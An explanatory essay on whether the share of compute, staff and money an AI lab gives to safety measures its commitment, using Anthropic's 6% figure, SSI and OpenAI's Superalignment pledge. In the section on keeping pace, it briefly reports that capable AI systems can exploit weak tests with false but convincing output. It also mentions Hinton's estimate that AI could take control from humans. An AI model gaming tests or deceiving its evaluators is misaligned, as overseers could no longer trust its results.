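# Is safety's share of resources the right measure of an AI lab's commitment?

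## What an AI lab divides: compute, people and money

A frontier lab, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Its capabilities work is meant mainly to make AI systems able to do more, and its safety work is meant mainly to understand or reduce the harm those systems could do. Outsiders often judge a lab's commitment to safety by the fraction of its resources that goes to safety work, and some scientists ask for at least a third. People disagree about whether this fraction measures commitment, and about whether it has much to do with how safe a lab's models turn out to be. The disagreement is hard to follow without knowing which resources a lab divides. The main ones are computing power, people and money.

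### What a lab does with its compute

"Compute" means computing power, measured in chip-hours or in the money spent on them. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI was using the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, and Anthropic the equivalent of more than a million. Cloud companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft own nearly all of these chips and rent them to the two labs. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in all of 2023, and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Josh You in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*.

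Most of these chips can do more than one job, so a lab has to choose how to use them. The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, simplifies the choice to a split among capabilities research, safety research and customers. In his model, extra compute for safety has to come from one of the other two. Taking it from capabilities research delays more capable models, while taking it from customers reduces their service without delaying those models.

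A real lab's accounts need a few more headings. Serving customers means running finished models to answer their requests, which is called inference. Capabilities research includes experiments on algorithms, making and filtering training data, training new models, and the lab's use of its own models for this work, for example as coding agents. Safety research also uses chips, for instance to test a model for dangerous behavior or study how it works inside. Safeguard classifiers are smaller models that monitor traffic for misuse. They reduce harm, but they are part of running a service, and the compute they need grows with the number of requests. At any given moment, some chips are idle because they are spares, are down, or are in new racks that aren't yet in use.

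### Why people and money give different answers

Researchers come up with ideas and write the code to test them, and compute runs the tests, as Tadepalli (2026) puts it in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*. Safety will probably get a different share of a lab's staff than of its compute, because safety research usually needs less compute than training a frontier model.

Safety's share can differ widely depending on whether people, compute or money is counted, as an invented example shows. Suppose a lab has 1,000 researchers, of whom 200 work on safety. Each safety researcher uses $1 million of compute a year, each of the others uses $4 million, and the lab pays every researcher $1 million a year. Safety then has 20% of the people, 5.9% of the research compute ($200 million of $3.4 billion), and 9.1% of the combined spending on pay and research compute ($400 million of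 $4.4 billion). A critic could accurately quote the 5.9% while the lab's press office quoted the equally accurate 20%.

If pay and compute are a lab's only costs and everyone earns the same, safety's share of money is an average of its shares of staff and compute, weighted by what the lab spends on each, so it falls between them. As compute spending outgrows payroll, the share of money moves toward the share of compute. Anthropic's compute spending is rising about fourfold a year, so safety's shares of money and compute there may soon be nearly equal, while its share of staff remains different.

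Compute gets most of the attention at present, partly because it is easier to check. Anthropic says it tracks compute because the allocation shows where developers concentrate their efforts and because compute is among the most verifiable inputs to AI research (quoted in Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). Chips leave logs of their use, while job titles are a poorer record of what people work on, since a researcher can work on safety one day and capabilities the next.

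### One lab, several safety shares

The safety share is safety work's fraction of a stated total:

safety share = resources used for safety work ÷ total resources of the stated kind

The word "stated" matters, because the choice of total can move the result as much as a real change in the lab would. A worked case is available in a proposal for slowing AI development. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argued that labs should regularly report how they use their compute and let outside auditors check the reports. A week later Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, set out what such a report might look like. Their numbers are an illustration and describe no actual company:

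| Use of compute | Part of the total |
|---|---|
| Serving customers | 19% |
| Customer use that feeds back into training | 2% |
| Safeguard classifiers | 4% |
| Capabilities research | 64% |
| Other ("non-capabilities") research | 4% |
| Idle | 7% |

Dean and Larsen define the 2% as part of customer use, but the column adds up to 100 only if the 2% is counted in addition to the 19%. The shares below are almost the same either way.

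The row closest to safety work is "other research", which the proposal defines as research compute with minimal effects on capabilities. Larsen and Dean (2026) give safety research as their example in a blog version of the proposal under the same title. If the whole row counts as safety work, safety's share is 4% of all compute (4 of 100 units), or 5.9% of research compute (4 of 68 units, with the other 64 going to capabilities). If the safeguard classifiers also count, the share rises to 8% of all compute, or 11.1% (8 of 72 units) when the total excludes customers and idle chips. The highest of these figures is nearly three times the lowest, although the allocation of compute is the same in each case.

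These figures are all calculated correctly, but they measure different things. A share of all compute depends heavily on how popular the lab's products are. If the lab in the example rented enough new chips to double its service to customers and did the same research as before, safety's share of all compute would drop from 4% to 3.3%, while its share of research compute would stay at 5.9%. The research total is therefore the better denominator for judging how a lab divides its research effort. Counting classifiers as safety compute creates a similar problem in the other direction, because a lab with more traffic to screen will show more "safety" compute without having learned anything new about its models.

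The gap between safety's shares of the two totals can also widen. Larsen and Dean give a second version of their example, in which the lab has moved compute away from capabilities research. Customers now get 51%, classifiers 11%, capabilities research 19% and other research 11%, with 7% still idle. Safety gets 11% of all compute and 11 out of 30, or 37%, of research compute. The lab would meet a one-third requirement based on research compute but fall far short of one based on all compute. Safety's share of research compute rose more than sixfold, from 5.9% to 37%, though compute in the "other research" row less than tripled. The rest of the increase comes from the fall in total research compute.

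Even a lab's total compute is hard to define. Amazon, Google and Microsoft run Anthropic's models for their own customers, and Epoch AI estimates that this took up roughly 10% of Anthropic's total compute in 2025. Epoch AI counts this compute because Anthropic pays for it, but a lab may be unable to use such chips for research. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI lab get their compute from their parent companies, which makes it hard to separate frontier AI from the parent's ordinary business. Epoch AI says it has not fully resolved this problem.

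Safety's measured share of compute also depends on the unit. Chips differ in power, so Epoch AI converts them to H100 equivalents using their rated speed in 8-bit operations per second. On that scale, about 700,000 of Amazon's Trainium2 chips equal 470,000 H100s. If a lab gave its safety teams older or weaker chips, counting chip-hours would overstate their share. Measuring in dollars can also change the result. Anthropic reportedly spent about 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud compute in 2025, while an OpenAI memo put Anthropic's data center capacity at the end of that year at about three-quarters of OpenAI's. Epoch AI suggests several possible reasons, including cheaper chips and growth late in the year.

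The numerator is no more certain than the denominator, because some work is hard to class as safety or capabilities. Training a model to follow instructions more faithfully, for example, can make it less likely to do harm and also makes it a better product. Dean and Larsen admit that a crisp definition is hard to give, and they count anything that improves capabilities as capabilities compute, even if it also helps safety. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, also prefer to count too much work as capabilities rather than too little. They consider the boundaries too fuzzy for a perfect classification, and they want a rule that slows capabilities and that companies can't easily game. That is sensible for their purpose, but as a measure of a lab's safety work, the resulting figure leaves out any that also makes models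 more capable. The figure can also include narrow product development, which Westover and Sheffield's non-capabilities category has room for but which isn't safety work. The 4% in the illustration is therefore a rough proxy for safety work, and it could be too low or too high.

### Anthropic's figure for July 2026

Anthropic published figures of its own on September 17, 2026, days after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a coordinated slowdown of frontier AI. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well the company oversees its AI agents, and how it allocates its compute.

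About 6% of the compute that Anthropic used for AI research and development in the week of July 13 to 20, 2026, went to safety research, according to the Chinese technology outlet IT之家 in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Since this is a share of research compute, the comparable figure in Dean and Larsen's illustration is the 5.9%, not the 4%. Safety research must have taken less than 6% of all the compute Anthropic used that week, because the company also uses compute to serve many customers.

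Anthropic's estimate left out work that advances both safety and capabilities, as well as the compute that runs its safety classifiers. The company therefore called the estimate conservative. It added that safety research generally needs less compute than frontier training, so the share does not directly show how much effort goes into safety. These points are fair, though a company that publishes a low number has an interest in making them. Counting the omitted work and compute would have raised the figure, but by an unknown amount. The classifiers' compute could probably be measured easily, but the work that serves both purposes could be a small or large part of what Anthropic does, depending on who classifies it.

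Two press accounts agree on the 6% figure but disagree about what a second figure, 12%, measures. IT之家 reports it as safety's share of the compute used for AI-driven research. EconoTimes, in *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*, reports it as AI-driven research's share of all research compute, in which case it doesn't measure safety.

A 6% share can still be a large sum of money. According to Epoch AI, most of Anthropic's compute spending in 2025 went to research and training. If even half of the nearly $10 billion that the company spent in the third quarter of 2026 went to research, and if the week in July was typical of that quarter, Anthropic spent about $300 million on compute for safety research in those three months. Both conditions are guesses, so this is only an order-of-magnitude estimate.

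The week may not have been typical, because research compute use is uneven. Suppose a large training run was using a third of Anthropic's research compute that week. If those chips had been serving customers instead, the same safety work would have made up 9% of research compute. A round of safety tests before a model's release could also raise the share for a week. A single week therefore gives only a rough estimate, but it makes it unlikely that narrowly defined safety research used anywhere near a third of Anthropic's research compute that July. It can't show whether the share was rising or falling, or how it changes in the weeks before a release, when a lab has the most reason to look for problems.

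Anthropic calls the numbers a snapshot and expects them to change if labs coordinate on a slowdown. It also plans to have evaluators from several outside organizations monitor these measures, with access to internal systems and data comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. A rival could report 12% just by counting its classifiers and its mixed work, so readers can't use the 6% to rank Anthropic against its competitors until other labs publish figures on the same definitions and someone independent checks them.

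## What commitment to safety means and how it could be measured

Even an accurate, independently checked figure of 6% would not settle whether Anthropic is committed to safety, because people use "commitment" to mean at least three things. The first is priority, meaning what a lab gives up for safety when safety conflicts with something else it wants. The second is self-binding, which means making a promise that the lab would be harmed by breaking. The third is results, meaning how far the lab has reduced the risk from AI. A lab can do well on any one of these and badly on the others.

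### Priority, self-binding and results

A lab's priority on safety shows only when safety conflicts with something else the lab wants. If a lab tests a finished model for dangerous behavior while waiting for a new data center to open, it gives up almost nothing, so the tests are little evidence of what it would do if testing delayed a profitable release. Measuring its priority would require knowing how much revenue, or how much of its lead over rivals, it would give up to remove a given risk. Effort is different from priority, because a rich lab can hire hundreds of safety researchers without going short of anything it wants, while a poor one may sacrifice a lot to hire ten.

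The classic account of self-binding is *An Essay on Bargaining* by the economist Thomas Schelling (1956), which describes how negotiators can gain by giving up some of their freedom of choice. Suppose a buyer thinks a house is worth $20,000 but wants the seller to believe that he won't pay more than $16,000. Saying so is not enough, since the seller knows the buyer would pay more if he had to. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays over $16,000. Buying at $17,000 would now cost him $22,000, more than the house is worth to him, and the seller can see that he would do better to refuse.

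Schelling's buyer wants a better price, while a lab mostly wants other people to believe its promise. By the mid-1970s Schelling was applying the same tactics to people trying to control their own behavior, which is closer to the position of a lab that expects to be tempted later. The arithmetic is the same in both settings. If a lab cares only about money, a promise holds it when

chance of having to pay × penalty > gain from breaking the promise

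Suppose a lab has promised to wait for an outside evaluator's approval, and releasing early would earn it an extra $2 billion. A guaranteed penalty of $3 billion would deter the lab. But if the lab thought it had only a 50% chance of paying, the expected penalty would be $1.5 billion, which is less than it would gain by breaking the promise.

Much of Schelling's essay is about how such devices fail. For example, the seller could pay the third party to cancel the bet. A lab's promise to its investors has the same weakness, because investors who would profit from an early release can waive it. A negotiator can also pledge his reputation, but this works only if the public can see both the promise and what he finally does. Vague terms also weaken a promise. One of Schelling's examples is "proportionate contributions", a phrase with several meanings. A promised safety share is also vague if the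 lab never states the total used to calculate it. The lab in Dean and Larsen's illustration could claim to have kept a promise of 10% by choosing the total that makes its share 11.1%.

Schelling thought that firm commitments usually have to be qualitative and rest on some principle, because a numerical scale has few natural stopping points apart from round numbers. On this view, a lab would find it easier to let safety's share of resources slip from 31% to 29% than to drop a rule such as "no release without an outside evaluator's approval". A commitment to "a third" would be somewhere in between, since people at least remember the number.

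A lab can bind itself to safety even if its chief executive is insincere, because an insincere executive will still keep a promise if the penalty for breaking it is severe enough. Sincerity alone doesn't bind the lab, since a sincere executive can have a change of heart or lose the job.

Results are the reduction in risk compared with what would have happened without the lab's work. They depend partly on competence, the ability to turn people and compute into safer systems. But a competent team can spend years on a problem that turns out to be too hard, and a mediocre lab can become safer by copying a method a rival has published. A lab can also get results without giving priority to safety. If customers prefer models that behave predictably, it might remove some dangers purely to increase sales.

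### Measuring inputs, decisions and outcomes

A good measure of commitment would change when the relevant kind of commitment changed, but not when only something else did, such as the number of customers. It would also allow a fair comparison between a lab of fifty people and one of five thousand. Outsiders would need to be able to see it, and it would need to be hard for labs to fake. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) treats fakeability as how hard it is to send a signal successfully without doing what it stands for, and also considers how perverse incentives can change a signal's meaning. A lab might report its safety share honestly while nobody cares about the figure, and much less honestly once investors or legislators start to reward it.

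Inputs such as staff, money and compute are the easiest to compare across labs, because dividing by each lab's total adjusts for size. But a lab can inflate its safety share by relabeling work, and even an accurate share shows only how much priority safety had when managers divided the budget.

A lab gives better evidence of its priorities when it delays a release, withholds a model, or moves chips away from a product team to finish a safety test. The evidence is stronger if the lab really loses sales as a result. But a lab could shelve a model it expected to sell badly and cite safety as the reason, and outsiders rarely see the internal disputes that end with the model being released. Decisions are also hard to compare across labs, since one lab may face a serious conflict between safety and sales every month while another may never have built a model worth withholding.

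The evidence for self-binding is in the terms of the promise: what would count as breaking it, who could enforce it, what the penalty would be, and whether the lab could change the terms alone. These terms bear on whether the promise is what foreign-policy analysts call a costly signal, a statement or action that makes the sender lose something if it backs down. *Decoding Intentions*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), recommends that policymakers use such signals in AI, but warns that they can be noisy and that transparency can conflict with privacy and security. For instance, a lab that withheld a model because it could help someone build a weapon might be unable to publish its best evidence for the decision.

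Outcomes, such as accidents, successful misuse and failures in testing, are the most direct measure of a lab's results, but the worst ones are rare. If a lab has a 2% chance of a severe accident each year, it has a 90% chance of getting through five years without one. A lab with a 10% chance each year still has a 59% chance of doing so. Five years without a severe accident would therefore be weak evidence of which lab is safer. Minor failures are more frequent and give more data, but a lab that looks harder will find more of them, so a high count could reflect either dangerous models or thorough testing.

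### A generous budget and an abandoned model

A lab could spend 40% of its research compute on safety and still release a model over the objections of its safety staff. The budget would show that the lab gave safety a high priority, since it could have used that compute to build stronger models. The release is probably the better test of its commitment, because the lab chose an immediate gain despite a specific warning. It isn't conclusive, as the safety staff could have been wrong and the managers may have had good evidence that the danger was small. An outsider would want to read the objection and the managers' answer, and to know how often the staff had won earlier disputes.

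If this lab had publicly given its safety staff a veto and then overruled them without consequences for itself, the promise was never binding, and if it had promised nothing, it was free to release the model all along. Its results might still be good, because the 40% could have paid for safeguards that removed most of the other dangers.

A second imaginary lab spends 2% on safety and abandons a finished model because tests show that it is dangerous. If the model would have earned a lot of money, this is strong evidence that the lab gives safety priority, and a critic who looked only at the budget would miss it. The decision is self-binding only if an earlier promise made it hard for the lab to do anything else, and the same managers could choose differently next year. As for results, the lab has spared the public one dangerous model, at least until a rival builds something similar, but a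 safety budget of 2% may not pay for enough testing to catch the next one.

To stop a dangerous model, a lab must detect it and then hold it back. Suppose a lab with a large safety budget detects 90% of its dangerous models but holds back only a third of those, so it stops 30%. A lab with a small one that detects half and holds back all of those stops 50%. The large budget is still valuable, because the first lab would stop 90% if it held back every dangerous model it detected. These numbers are invented and ignore the possibility of repairing a dangerous model, but the example shows how a lab can devote a high share of its resources to safety, report that share accurately, and still have a poor safety record.

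### Equal shares in unequal labs

If a lab with 50 researchers and a lab with 5,000 each assign 20% of them to safety, the small lab has ten safety researchers and the large lab has a thousand. Both have given up the same fraction of their researchers, so it is reasonable to start by assuming that they give safety the same priority. The sacrifice may still differ, because diverting ten people could bankrupt a start-up, whereas a large lab might hardly be affected by diverting a thousand.

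Two labs that each spend 20% of their resources on safety may get very different results. A thousand safety staff can test far more than ten can, but the larger lab's models may also be more capable and reach many more users, which gives its staff more risk to deal with. This year's spending also doesn't commit either lab to spending the same share next year. If a lab promises a share, as OpenAI did in 2023 when it pledged 20% of its compute to safety research, outsiders can check whether it keeps the promise, provided they can see how the compute is used.

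Many arguments about the safety share mix these senses. A critic who calls Anthropic's 6% too low is usually complaining about priority, because the company chose to use chips for something else that it could have given to safety. A defender might reply that 6% could be about $300 million of compute in a quarter, which concerns effort and possibly results. Someone else might object that Anthropic published the 6% as a measurement and could halve it next month, which concerns self-binding. All three could be right, and they would disagree only if one of them claimed that the figure settled whether the company was committed.

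### Safe Superintelligence, a lab with safety in its name

Safe Superintelligence Inc., or SSI, is a harder case because it refuses the division between safety and capabilities that a safety share requires. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and former chief scientist of OpenAI, started it in June 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. On its website, Safe Superintelligence describes itself as having "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence", meaning an AI that far surpasses people but does no catastrophic harm. Sutskever has said that he means safe in the way that nuclear safety is, as opposed to the "trust and safety" work of internet companies, according to GZERO Media's *What is “safe” superintelligence?*

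SSI's safety share depends heavily on what counts as safety work. If its whole business is making superintelligence safe, the share is 100%. Under Dean and Larsen's rule, which counts anything that improves capabilities as capabilities compute, it might be close to zero. The July 2026 announcement of SSI's partnership with the chipmaker Nvidia doesn't settle which figure to use, because it describes SSI's research as a single route to an AI that is both "powerful and robustly aligned" (NVIDIA, 2026).

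SSI states on its website that it plans to advance capabilities "as fast as possible" while its safety "always remains ahead". Read literally, this is a rule that capabilities must wait whenever safety falls behind. But the statement doesn't define "ahead" or name anyone who would check, so an outsider couldn't identify a violation. The deal with Nvidia was a natural occasion to apply the rule. According to Dina (2026), in *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*, SSI said the investment would let it increase its compute tenfold within 12 months, and explained that its research had become "worth scaling". That explanation is compatible with safety being ahead, but it isn't evidence of it. The increase in compute could also leave safety's share of resources unchanged.

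SSI also says that its business model insulates safety from short-term commercial pressure. Having no customers does remove some temptations, such as rushing out a model to match a competitor's. Sutskever made this case to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025, saying that companies in the market have to join a "rat race" that forces them into difficult trade-offs. Yet when Patel asked whether SSI still planned to go straight to superintelligence without selling anything first, he answered "Maybe." He said the plan might change because superintelligence could take a long time and because the world benefits from seeing powerful AI in use. He had also come to put more weight on releasing AI gradually. These may be good reasons, including for safety, since people can prepare better for something they have seen. But his answer shows that SSI can drop its insulation, and it has stated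 no penalty for doing so, which makes the policy a weak form of self-binding.

There is even less evidence about results. According to *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?* (2026), by the forecasting company FutureSearch, SSI had released no model, product, paper or public demonstration by November 14, 2026, 29 months after its founding. It had raised about $8 billion and employed roughly 50 people. SSI's models have presumably not harmed the public so far because they have stayed in the laboratory, but a company with nothing worth releasing would have the same record. Nvidia says it gained rare access to SSI's research before entering the partnership, but it is also SSI's supplier and investor, and its announcement reports no safety tests.

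## Safety's share as the yardstick: a third, a fifth or a fixed minimum

Safe Superintelligence is unusual in treating safety and capabilities as one job. At most frontier labs, safety teams compete with other teams for chips, and there is a serious argument that safety's share of compute shows how much the company cares about safety. Compute is scarce and a lab can move it between uses, so how the lab divides it reveals its priorities. Danger grows with capabilities, so safety work has to grow too. A percentage also lets outsiders compare labs of different sizes, and they can count and audit compute more directly than they can judge a lab's intentions.

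### The argument for the share

Compute is scarce, so a lab that keeps giving it to safety experiments is showing a preference for them over other uses. In a securities filing that Gan quotes, Anthropic calls its compute "a single, fungible pool", which it divides among customers, its own internal use, and researching and building models. Anthropic also says that demand for compute has historically exceeded supply.

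The pool may be less flexible than this suggests, since the same filing warns that Anthropic could end up with leased or dedicated infrastructure that suits its needs poorly. A more serious objection is that a low share may only mean that safety researchers, who often need fewer chips, didn't ask for more. Defenders of the share can reply that this can be checked. If managers refused a safety team's request for more chips, the low share does reflect a priority. The share is most informative alongside a record of refused requests, which outsiders rarely see.

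Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023) argue in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* that safety has to keep pace with capabilities. The paper has 25 authors, including Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the founders of modern AI, and the journal *Science* published it in May 2024. They argue that the main safety problems are unlikely to go away by themselves as models improve, and that training bigger models won't solve them. More capable systems are better at exploiting weak tests, for example by producing output that is false but convincing, and larger models are harder to interpret. Investment in training the most advanced models was tripling every year, while only an estimated 1–3% of AI publications were about safety.

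All this supports more safety work, but "keeping pace" doesn't have to mean a constant percentage. If risk grows faster than compute, a constant share will be too small, and if risk grows more slowly, the share may eventually be wasteful. Some safety work also carries over from one model to the next. For example, a good method for detecting when a model is lying may take few resources to apply to the next model. Bengio and colleagues themselves note that some aspects of robustness, meaning reliable behavior in new situations, improve as models get larger.

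The best reply is that nobody knows how risk and compute are related, and a share at least grows automatically as the lab's compute does. In Gan's model compute doubles every six months, so a lab that keeps safety at 5% gives it twice as much compute after half a year. A promise of a fixed number of chips would soon be trivial by comparison. This is a good reason to state a long-term promise as a share, though it doesn't support any particular size.

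Labs can seldom be compared in practice, because they seldom publish the figures. In 2025 CBS News reported that it had asked several AI labs how much of their compute went to safety research, and that none gave a number (*“Godfather of AI” Geoffrey Hinton warns AI could take control from humans*). Anthropic's 6% is an exception, but it covers only one week. The lack of disclosure is a fault of the labs rather than of the measure, and a government could require them to report.

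Another advantage of a common percentage is that it can bind rivals at once. Hinton told BNN Bloomberg (2024) that if one of the big companies pulled out of the race, the others would keep going. He doubted that companies would voluntarily set aside about a third of their computing resources for safety testing, but he was more hopeful about a rule requiring all of them to do so. If only one lab gives up a third of its research compute, it may fall behind. If its competitors give up the same fraction, its position should change much less, except relative to labs the rule doesn't cover, such as those in other countries.

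Compute is also easier to audit than most of what a lab does. Research that Gan cites found that compute can be detected and measured, and that cloud providers can tell whether a job is training a model or running one. The purpose of a job is much harder to see. Safety researchers sometimes deliberately train a model to misbehave to test whether their methods can catch it, and from the outside this looks like any other training run. *How to pace the US frontier*, a 2026 set of proposals from the AI Futures Project, predicts that regulators will find it very difficult to separate safety research from capabilities research, partly because companies know more about their own work than any regulator does.

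The group proposes counting compute toward a lab's safety minimum only if the lab publishes the code and results, apart from approved exceptions such as code that reveals a model's architecture. A lab would have little reason to pass off capabilities research as safety work, because it would fund the research alone and share the benefits with its competitors. The purpose of the research would therefore matter less, and auditors would mostly have to check that it had been published.

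The AI Futures Project admits that, because the rule makes labs publish their safety code, they may keep their best production code out of the experiments. The results may then be less relevant to the models people actually use. Auditors would also be verifying the share of compute used for published research. That share is probably a decent proxy for safety work if labs have no better reason to publish, but it would miss useful safety research that is too sensitive to release.

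These replies show that safety's share is worth knowing, especially where a safety team wants more compute than it gets. But none of them implies a particular number, and the public debate has mostly been about numbers.

### Where the third comes from

The demand for a third dates from at least October 2023, when scientists from China, the West and elsewhere met at Ditchley Park, near Oxford, for the first International Dialogue on AI Safety. Bengio convened the meeting with Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell and Ya-Qin Zhang. According to the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), the signatories called on leading developers to commit at least a third of their AI research and development spending to safety. They also called on government agencies to fund academic and nonprofit work on AI safety and governance in at least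 the same proportion.

They reasoned that adequate safety would take "immense research progress". Advanced systems would have to be demonstrably aligned with their designers' intentions, robust against attackers and rare failures, and under sufficient human control. This explains why the signatories wanted much more research, but not why they chose a third.

The group repeated the demand in March 2024 in its *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), this time arguing that the field needed more money to grow. Two months later the *Science* paper asked major technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety. Six people signed the Ditchley statement and also co-wrote the *Science* paper: Bengio, Yao, Russell, Zhang, Dawn Song and Gillian Hadfield, so the three appeals are closer to one group's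 repeated judgment than to three independent estimates. By September 2024 the emphasis seems to have changed. AGORA, a website that tracks AI policy documents, summarizes the *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), from the same series of meetings, as a call for AI safety institutes, emergency preparedness, a framework for assuring safety and independent research on verification. The summary doesn't mention a spending share.

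Bengio and colleagues come closest to giving a reason for the number. They describe a third as "comparable to their funding for AI capabilities", which suggests a principle of rough parity. But if a lab divides its research budget only between safety and capabilities, a third for safety leaves twice as much for capabilities. The two would be equal only if the remaining third went to something else. To support the demand, they cite only a 2021 paper on unsolved problems in machine learning safety, and they don't estimate how the danger from AI would change if labs spent a third instead of a fifth or a half.

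The one-third figure is thus a judgment, and probably meant as one, but it can still be useful. Someone who thinks the right share is somewhere between 15% and 60% can confidently tell a lab at 6% to spend more on safety. They would have much less reason to tell a lab at 25% the same, and it would be a mistake to treat that lab as uncommitted because it fell short of a third.

Even the comparison with 6% is inexact, because Bengio and colleagues want the money to go to "AI safety and ethical use". They include reducing bias, assessing risks to society and building defenses against AI-enabled attacks. Anthropic's figure uses a narrower definition, so the company is probably closer to a third than 6% suggests.

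Hinton told CBS News that labs should use "like a third" of their computing power for safety research. He may not have intended a precise difference from the paper he co-wrote, but taken literally, this is a larger demand. In the first of Dean and Larsen's imaginary allocations, research used 68 of a lab's 100 units of compute. A third of that would be about 23 units. A third of all compute would be 33 units, or nearly half of the research total if the lab took none from its customers.

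Hinton also puts the chance that AI eventually takes control from humans at 10% to 20%. If he is right, a very large safety effort is easy to justify. But his estimate alone doesn't justify a share of one third, because the right amount also depends on how much risk the extra spending would remove.

### Minimum shares as regulation

The AI Futures Project's proposal is more detailed and more openly provisional. The group wrote it in about a week, after more than 1,000 employees of frontier labs signed an open letter asking the US government to support tools for slowing AI development. One option would require labs to use at least 70% of their compute to serve outside customers and at least 25% for published safety research, leaving at most 5% for capabilities research.

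These are shares of all compute. Safety would get 25 of the 30 units of research compute, or 83%, far more than the scientists' third. But the scientists wanted more safety research, whereas the AI Futures Project mainly wants to slow down the most advanced models, and most of the slowdown would come from the 70% minimum for customers. A lab could meet both minimums without giving safety any real priority, because the law left it no more profitable use for the chips.

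The proposal gives 25% and 70% as examples. It would start with a safety minimum of about 5%, on the reasoning that so small a share would do little harm even if labs effectively spent all of it on capabilities. Regulators would then adjust the publication rules until the compute was producing safety progress without too much capabilities progress, and only then raise the minimum to something like 25%. In the meantime, the proposal recommends a pilot with a minimum of 5–20%. The low starting point therefore has a stated rationale, but the 25% figure is a guess to be corrected with experience.

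Some safety work seems bound to advance capabilities too. When the AI Futures Project modeled the effect of its minimums, it assumed that the 25% of compute for safety would advance capabilities as much as another 5% spent on them directly. On that assumption, capabilities would advance as if they received 10% of compute, twice what the rule appears to allow.

The paper also raises a deeper doubt about fixed shares. It estimates that a constant limit on research compute gains most of its extra time while models are still relatively weak, and it would prefer to gain that time later, when the danger is greater and better models can help with safety research. Its preferred alternative is for independent assessors to estimate each company's risk, with a legal maximum. But a fixed share, though cruder, is harder to manipulate. Risk estimates depend on judgment, so companies would try to influence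 them and a hostile government could abuse them.

The Institute for Progress, a think tank, proposes a conditional rule instead. The government would specify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. If a lab crossed one, the government would encourage it to move resources from that work toward serving customers or making AI research safer. A low safety share would therefore be acceptable until the evidence of danger changed. Unlike a fixed minimum, though, this rule works only if somebody recognizes the threshold in time.

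Gan's model comes closest to deriving a share for safety. Taking his main inputs from the AI Futures Project's example, he asks how a regulator should divide compute to minimize the chance of catastrophe, given limits on delay and on what customers lose. He finds that committing to a constant share before anyone knows how well safety research works loses little, as long as that research doesn't also advance capabilities, and that safety should get more compute early on, relative to customers, because knowledge gained early gives protection for longer. These results follow mathematically from assumed levels of risk, and Gan says that his numbers describe a scenario built from judgments about risk.

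### OpenAI's 20%

The best-known safety share is one that a lab chose for itself. On July 5, 2023, OpenAI announced Superalignment, a team that would look for ways to control AI systems much smarter than people. Sutskever, who was still at OpenAI, led it with Jan Leike, the company's head of alignment, and they gave themselves four years. They planned to build an automated researcher about as capable as a human one and then use "vast amounts of compute" to multiply its work, so the team clearly needed chips.

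In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI pledged "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". The company didn't explain why it had chosen 20%. Leike said at the time that this was "not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

The pledge could also turn out to be small, because the words "secured to date" tie it to the compute OpenAI had in July 2023, and frontier labs' compute grows very fast. Suppose OpenAI had 1 unit of compute in the first year and the amount tripled every year, to 3, 9 and 27 units, for a four-year total of 40. If OpenAI gave safety a fifth of the first year's amount every year, safety would get 0.2 units a year, or 0.8 in total. OpenAI would have kept its promise with 2% of its compute over the four years. Safety's yearly share would fall from 20% to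 6.7%, then 2.2%, then 0.7%.

Even this may be too generous a reading. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, an investigation for *Fortune*, reports a source's account that nobody ever told the team how to calculate the 20%. It might have meant 20% in each of the four years or 5% in each, or perhaps 1% or 2% for three years and most of the compute in the last. In the same example, the possible meanings differ by a factor of 40:

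| What OpenAI might have promised | Safety compute over four years | Share of the 40 units |
|---|---|---|
| 5% of the first year's level, every year | 0.2 units | 0.5% |
| 20% of the first year's level, every year | 0.8 units | 2% |
| 20% of each year's actual compute | 8 units | 20% |

Many people probably had the last of these in mind. It fits the wording only if "secured" includes chips that OpenAI had already arranged to receive later, and the company never arranged for more. Promising to leave most of the compute until the fourth year would also be the opposite of the best strategy in Gan's model, since safety knowledge gained late has less time to be useful.

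By Kahn's account, the team didn't get the compute it was promised, on any ordinary reading of the promise. About half a dozen people familiar with its work told him that it never received anything close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured as of July 2023. That total was fixed, so the later growth of OpenAI's compute doesn't explain the shortfall. The team had to rely on the company's regular compute budget, which managers reassessed every quarter. Researchers could ask for extra "flex" capacity between budgets, but OpenAI's leaders routinely turned down the Superalignment team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, told the team about the refusals, and the sources said that others, including Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, took part in the decisions.

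The team did publish some research, including a paper in December 2023 on using a weaker model to control a stronger one. One source said that the shortage of compute held back the team's more ambitious ideas. The team had asked for chips and been refused, so the usual excuse for a low safety share, that safety researchers don't need many chips, doesn't apply.

The sources disagreed about when the compute shortages started. Five said the shortages got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever and other board members fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, who soon returned. Sutskever never came back to work, and the team lost the only member with enough influence to argue successfully for its compute. Another source said the team had been short of compute from the beginning. On the first account, the pledge seems to have depended on Sutskever's influence in the company, but the second suggests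 that even his influence wasn't enough to secure the compute.

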